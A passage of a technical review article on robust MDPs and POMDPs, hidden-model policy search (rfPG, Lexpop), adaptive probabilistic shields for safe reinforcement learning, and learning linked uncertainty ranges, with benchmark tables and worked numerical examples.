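Krale and colleagues also found that in some robust POMDPs, an algorithm can identify the best policy by considering only a few simple kinds of behaviour by nature. Good results on such a problem do not show that the algorithm can handle a more capable nature. In the coin game, for example, an algorithm that considers only natures that ignore the signal would choose the policy worth 66⅔, which is the wrong one if nature reacts. The researchers built three benchmarks that require considering a wider range of nature's policies, and their experiments confirmed that assuming a naive nature does not solve them.

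Another 2025 method from Jansen's group, led by Maris Galesloot, trains the agent against an opponent that adapts to it. As Suilen describes it, the method first trains a neural network on one POMDP from the uncertainty set and extracts a policy with finite memory. It then computes the policy's exact worst-case value, finds the probabilities that are bad for this policy, and uses them in the next round of training.

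Suilen compares it with the convex-optimisation method that Cubuktepe and colleagues introduced in 2020. The numbers are worst-case expected costs, so lower is better. The second column gives the cost if the agent could see the state, which no policy for the hidden version can beat:

| Task | State visible | Convex optimisation, memory size 3 | Convex optimisation, memory size 9 | Neural method, median of 20 runs | Neural method, best run |
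|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.24 | 116.03 | 116.58 | 103.30 | 102.03 |
| Avoid | 18.05 | 20.07 | 29.51 | 18.51 | 18.16 |
| Evade | 31.19 | 37.97 | 39.78 | 37.61 | 36.65 |
| Intercept | 16.99 | 31.57 | 101.12 | 47.82 | 31.61 |

The aircraft task is collision avoidance, and the others are grid worlds with adversaries. The neural method's median is better in three of the four tasks, though only slightly in Evade. In Intercept, the older method with the small memory does best, and the best of the 20 neural runs only about matches it. The older method did worse with the larger memory in every task. Any policy that fits in a smaller memory also fits in a larger one, so the method's local search is the cause.

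### Tools and complexity since the survey

Suilen and colleagues ended the survey by asking for shared benchmarks, tools that handle more kinds of uncertainty sets and goals, and more attention to assumptions that papers leave implicit.

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2025), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, answered much of the first request. Their software handles many kinds of uncertainty sets that are rectangular by state and action. It solves models with a million states in under a minute because it never writes out the game between agent and nature in full. They tested it on ordinary MDPs from an established benchmark collection, to which they added uncertainty sets.

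They also found that PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl, a newer tool for interval MDPs, stop value iteration without guaranteeing that the result is close to the true value. If the iteration starts from zero and stops early, the result is too low. This errs on the safe side for a probability of success, but for an expected cost it makes a policy look better than it is. Meggendorfer and colleagues compute bounds on the remaining error throughout the run.

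For most goals, their fast algorithms with error bounds require that the possible outcomes of each action are known and only the probabilities are unknown. The 2022 learning method also assumes this. One of their examples shows what can go wrong otherwise. On each try, a system reaches the goal with probability p, fails permanently with probability p², and otherwise returns to the start. Its chance of eventually reaching the goal is 1/(1 + p), or about 0.91 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01. At p = 0, the system never leaves the start, and the chance drops to zero. If nature chooses p to maximize this chance, it has no best choice, because a smaller positive p is always better.

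*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez and a co-author, April 2026) examines how hard robust MDPs are to solve exactly. Users normally describe an uncertainty set by inequalities, such as lower and upper bounds, but some earlier results assumed a list of its corners, which can be exponentially long. Pérez and the co-author proved that for discounted reward and sets that are rectangular by state and action, computing a policy's exact worst-case value takes polynomial time even from the inequalities. Finding the best policy also takes polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed in advance. If the discount factor is part of the input, a polynomial-time algorithm would also solve parity games, a class of two-player games, in polynomial time, and whether that is possible is a long-standing open question.

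## 2025 and 2026: agents that act on a model they know to be imperfect

A separate range for each probability suits small measurement errors, but it describes some kinds of ignorance badly. Suppose a robot has to cross a room without knowing the location of a single, fixed rock. If each cell of the room had its own range for the chance of hitting a rock, then in the worst case there would be a rock in front of the robot wherever it went, and every policy would look hopeless.

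### One policy for many possible worlds

AIhub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) uses the example of a robot and a rock to introduce the hidden-model POMDP, a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and signals but different transition probabilities or rewards. One of them is the real environment, but the agent does not know which. In the survey's terms, the uncertainty is static and generally not rectangular, because nature picks one model at the start and must keep it. A policy's worst-case value is its lowest value in any of the candidate models.

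Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, work through a small version with three possible rock positions. The robot cannot see where it is, but it can detect a rock in its current row. Wind sometimes pushes it south, and each collision carries a penalty of 100. The best policy for any one rock position averages at least one collision in at least one of the other two. A policy with only two memory states does far better by using them to infer where the rock is. Its worst case is equivalent to at most a 2 percent chance of a single collision.

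The algorithm that found this policy, rfPG, repeats two steps. It finds the candidate model in which the current policy does worst, then makes ten small adjustments that improve the policy in that model.

In a simpler case, the rock blocks either the left or the right of two gaps, and a robot without sensors picks the left gap with probability x. At x = 0.8, the worst case is a rock on the left, and the robot gets through with probability 0.2. Lowering x to 0.55 raises this probability to 0.45. Lowering x by the same amount again brings it to 0.3, where the worst case is a rock on the right and the robot gets through with probability 0.3. The next round therefore raises x towards the best value, 0.5.

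As the example shows, the worst-case value can fall from one round to the next, so rfPG keeps the best policy it has found so far. It may not find the best possible policy, but the worst-case value it reports for its policy is exact as long as the real environment is among the candidates.

Checking each candidate model separately would take too long when there are many, so Galesloot and colleagues merge whatever the candidates have in common. A step from the robot's starting cell has the same effect wherever the rock is, so one copy of that transition is enough for all three models. PAYNT, a verification tool, then searches the merged model for the worst candidate.

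For comparison, the researchers ran two existing planning methods, each in two ways: solving the candidates one by one and keeping the most robust policy, or solving for an average over all of them. These methods could not handle the full sets, so they got ten randomly chosen candidates. The researchers also ran rfPG on the same ten. Every method had an hour. In the table, 1 stands for the worst-case value that rfPG reached when it used the full set, and higher is better:

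| Task | Candidate models | Best older method, ten candidates | rfPG, ten candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with 2 obstacles | 81 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network scheduling | 140 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoiding patrols | 1,600 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Mars rover scheduling | about 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Grid with 5 obstacles | about 12,000 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Power management | about 131,000 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

rfPG is well ahead on the three large sets but has no clear advantage on the small ones. The patrol results vary too much between runs to rank the methods. For the rover and the grid with five obstacles, most of rfPG's lead comes from using the full set, since it is only slightly better than the older methods when given the same ten candidates. For power management, it does much better even with the same ten. Picking a random candidate in each round, instead of the worst one, works almost as well for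 network scheduling but much worse for power management.

All of these tests were simulations with a finite number of states. The number of states also limits rfPG, because every adjustment requires a calculation over all of them. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) replaced that calculation with training in simulation. Their method, Lexpop, follows the same cycle as Galesloot's earlier neural method for robust POMDPs, in which a small finite-memory policy imitates the network, but Lexpop trains the network on all the worst-case models found so far.

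Lexpop did slightly worse than rfPG on the rover task and the grid with five obstacles, which have fewer than 400 states. On a task with moving obstacles and 262,000 states, its typical worst-case value was −87, against −2,114 for rfPG. On a drone task with 44,000 states, it succeeded with probability 0.59 in the worst case, against 0.01 for rfPG. In both of these larger tasks, however, the researchers had to run rfPG without memory because it was too slow otherwise. Lexpop can also lose performance in its imitation step. In a large patrol task, the gap between the network and the extracted policy widened as the network improved, because the policy's small memory could not hold everything the network used.

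### Shields that change as the agent learns

rfPG and Lexpop plan before the agent acts. An agent that learns by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning, also needs protection while it is still learning. The optimistic exploration in the 2022 learning loop offered none.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) proposed a shield that uses formal verification to compute how risky each decision is and keeps the learner away from actions that are too dangerous. In tests on Pac-Man and service robots, learning with the shield took orders of magnitude fewer episodes, or runs through the task. But such a shield needs the true probabilities, which a learning agent usually lacks.

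In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues compute the shield from what the agent has learned so far. As in the 2022 paper, the agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

The shield has three settings: a horizon h, a risk limit θ and a fallback margin κ. For each action, a model checker computes the probability of staying safe for the next h steps if the agent takes that action now and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if this probability is at least 1 − θ. If no action in a state qualifies, the shield allows the safest one and any other whose probability is within κ of that action's.

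The default settings are h = 100, θ = 0.05 and κ = 0.01. If three actions are safe with probabilities 0.97, 0.96 and 0.90, the shield allows the first two because they reach 0.95. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.895 and 0.80, none reaches 0.95, so the fallback applies and allows the first two.

The shield applies the limit θ to each step separately, without counting the risks the agent has already taken, so θ does not limit the risk of a whole episode. Suppose an action carries an immediate risk of 4 percent and leaves the agent somewhere it could stay safe from then on. The shield allows this action, and it allows a similar one at the next step. An agent that takes 20 such actions in a row has a 56 percent chance of an accident.

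When the model has ranges instead of exact probabilities, the shield can use either end of the range. In an example from the paper, an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10 and 30 percent, and the application's limit is 20 percent. A robust shield uses 30 percent and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10 percent and allows it.

Brorholt and colleagues reuse the three estimators from 2022: MAP, which gives single numbers, and PAC and LUI, which give ranges. The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. After every 1,000 episodes, the program updates the model from all the data so far and computes a new shield.

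### Caution that prevents learning

Suppose the true risk in the example is 12 percent. The action is then acceptable, but the robust shield blocks it because the range reaches 30 percent. Only more trials could narrow the range, and the shield prevents them. A robust shield treats an action the agent has hardly tried the same as one known to be dangerous.

An optimistic shield avoids this trap by letting the agent take a risky action until the data indicate that it is unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues use a robust shield by default, but at each step the agent has a 0.05 probability of picking at random from all actions, including blocked ones. This happens about five times in 100 steps, so the shield makes training safer but does not guarantee safety.

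The gap also yields data slowly. With four actions to choose from, random exploration tries a given blocked action on about 1 in 80 visits to the state, or roughly a dozen times in 1,000 visits. A dozen trials can narrow a LUI range from almost full width to about 0.45. In the 2022 grid example, the same number of trials would leave a PAC range with a half-width of about 0.7, which rules out almost nothing.

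When the researchers let the agent explore only allowed actions, it tended to stop trying new actions once the shield allowed a single route. That route was good enough in some environments, but in the antlion and gravity environments the agent missed better ones.

### How the shields performed

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations in five simulated environments and repeated each run 100 times. The table shows the final policies learned with the default settings, a robust shield and LUI ranges. A model checker computed the probability of an unsafe episode from the true probabilities.

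| Environment | Task | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Keep a vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | Get around a predator; the risk of slipping towards it grows as the agent gets closer | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | Reach one of several goals without falling into a hole | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | Choose between a safe road and a more rewarding, riskier one | 5.12 | 0.0% |
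| Gravity | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it | 8.27 | 3.9% |

Without a shield, the agent's final policy was unsafe in 99.2 percent of episodes in the gravity environment and 40.1 percent in crossroads. Every violation carried a penalty during training, but the rewards for risky behaviour outweighed the penalties. In most environments, training with the adaptive shield led to about as many violations as training with an "oracle" shield computed from the true probabilities. Training without a shield was generally less safe, especially in crossroads and gravity.

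Imperfect knowledge still lowers the reward. In the gravity experiment, the oracle shield led to a policy with a reward of 19.86 and 4.5 percent unsafe episodes. The adaptive shield's policy was about as safe but earned less than half the reward.

Robust shields did not always produce the safest policies. In the aircraft environment, the agent found a mediocre route early and collected data along it, which narrowed the ranges there. The robust shield then rated this route safer than less explored ones and kept the agent on it. Learning the other plane's random movements also takes more data than learning about a fixed obstacle, so the shield mostly had to use its fallback rule.

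The choice of estimator also mattered. In antlion, the agent reached the goal along narrow paths with LUI and PAC, but with MAP it hardly left the area around the start. This is probably because MAP's imaginary observations at first make a slip look as probable as the intended move. PAC's ranges sometimes stayed too wide for any action to pass the normal limit.

More frequent shield updates made aircraft episodes less safe but gravity episodes safer. With a new shield every 250 episodes, 12.9 percent of aircraft episodes were unsafe, compared with 7.0 percent when the shield changed every 2,000. In gravity, frequent updates led to no unsafe episodes but a reward of −2.32, while infrequent updates led to 8.2 percent unsafe episodes and a reward of 12.92.

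The horizon had the clearest effect. In crossroads, a shield that looked 75 or fewer steps ahead let the agent take the riskier road, and 40.1 percent of episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, no episodes were unsafe. In gravity, lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1 to 1.5 percent but also cut the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

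In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead learn a robust MDP from sampled transitions, then build a shield that is correct with a chosen confidence, and only then train the agent. One version does not require knowing which transitions are possible, only the smallest probability that any of them can have. Brorholt and colleagues object to collecting the data first because nothing protects the agent while it collects them. Learning the model first makes sense when samples come from a simulator or existing records, but is hard to justify when each sample is a real flight.

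### Probabilities with a common cause

The adaptive shield learns about each state and action separately, as the 2022 method does. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) argue that this wastes information when the same hidden quantities affect many transitions. Separate ranges then allow impossible combinations, as in the survey's example, and make policies too cautious.

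Their example is a Mars rover that receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability that a command gets through is

v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of the channels (unrelated to the shield's risk limit), and v₁ and v₂ are known weights that depend on the position. Each range learned at one position limits which pairs of reliabilities are possible. Together, the ranges leave a region of pairs that fit all the data.

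Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 at position A, 0.2 and 0.8 at position C, and 0.5 each at position B, between them. The data show that the probability is between 0.77 and 0.87 at A and between 0.53 and 0.63 at C. The formula for B is the average of the other two, so the probability at B must be between 0.65 and 0.75, even if the rover has never been there. With separate ranges, the probability at B could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

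This would help with the shielding dilemma. If a dangerous place shares its hidden causes with safe ones, an agent can learn about the danger without going there.

The set of models that fit the region is not rectangular, and finding a robust policy for such a set is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge the set in ways that make it easier to solve and keep the statistical guarantee valid. They compare three versions:

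- **Separate choices from the region.** Nature may pick a different pair of reliabilities for each state and action, but only from the region. This is the tightest version and usually the slowest, because it requires an optimisation for every state and action in each round of value iteration.
- **One range per formula.** The method computes the lowest and highest value that each formula can take over the region, as in the calculation for B. The result is an ordinary interval MDP with narrower ranges.
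- **One range per hidden quantity.** This needs the fewest calculations but discards the link between the two reliabilities. In the example, B's range widens to between 0.62 and 0.78, and A's to between 0.74 and 0.90, which is worse than the range learned directly.

The researchers sampled 100,000 runs in each of six simulated domains and built all the models from the same data, with 99.9 percent confidence. They computed lower and upper bounds on the value of the policy that is best under the true probabilities. Even for the separate ranges in their comparison, they pooled data from transitions with identical formulas.

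| Task | States | Bounds from separate ranges | Bounds from one range per formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (probability) | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 |
| Mars rover (probability) | 1,749,083 | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 |
| Betting game | 93,825 | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| Engagement | 19,994 | 39.1 to 45.4 | 41.3 to 43.8 |
| Parallel betting | 21,006 | 26.4 to 40.6 | 31.1 to 32.9 |

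For the rover, the linked ranges guarantee success with a probability of about 0.6, while separate ranges guarantee nothing. Linking them took little extra time, 2,306 seconds instead of 2,169. The tightest version did not finish any of the three rover models within two hours. On the aircraft task, it improved the bounds only to between 0.769 and 0.838 and took about five times as long as computing one range per formula. Computing one range per formula also took more than two hours on the largest parallel betting model, which has 185,209 different formulas.

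When the agent chose its own actions optimistically, as in the 2022 loop, the tightest version needed as little as a tenth of the runs that separate ranges needed to reach the same guarantee.

The method depends on knowing the formulas. If the rover's signal also depends on dust, and the formula leaves dust out, the region may exclude the true values and the guarantee no longer holds. The method sometimes reveals such a mistake, because a wrong formula can produce learned ranges that no pair of reliabilities fits. With correct formulas and 99.9 percent confidence, this happens at most once in 1,000 times. When no pair fits, the researchers go back to separate ranges. But a wrong formula can also fit the data, and then the method does not detect the mistake.

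The factored method that Schnitzer, Abate and Parker presented at AAAI 2026 relies on a different kind of structure. It suits systems made of parts with independent uncertainties, where the agent can learn about each part separately instead of about every combination of their states.
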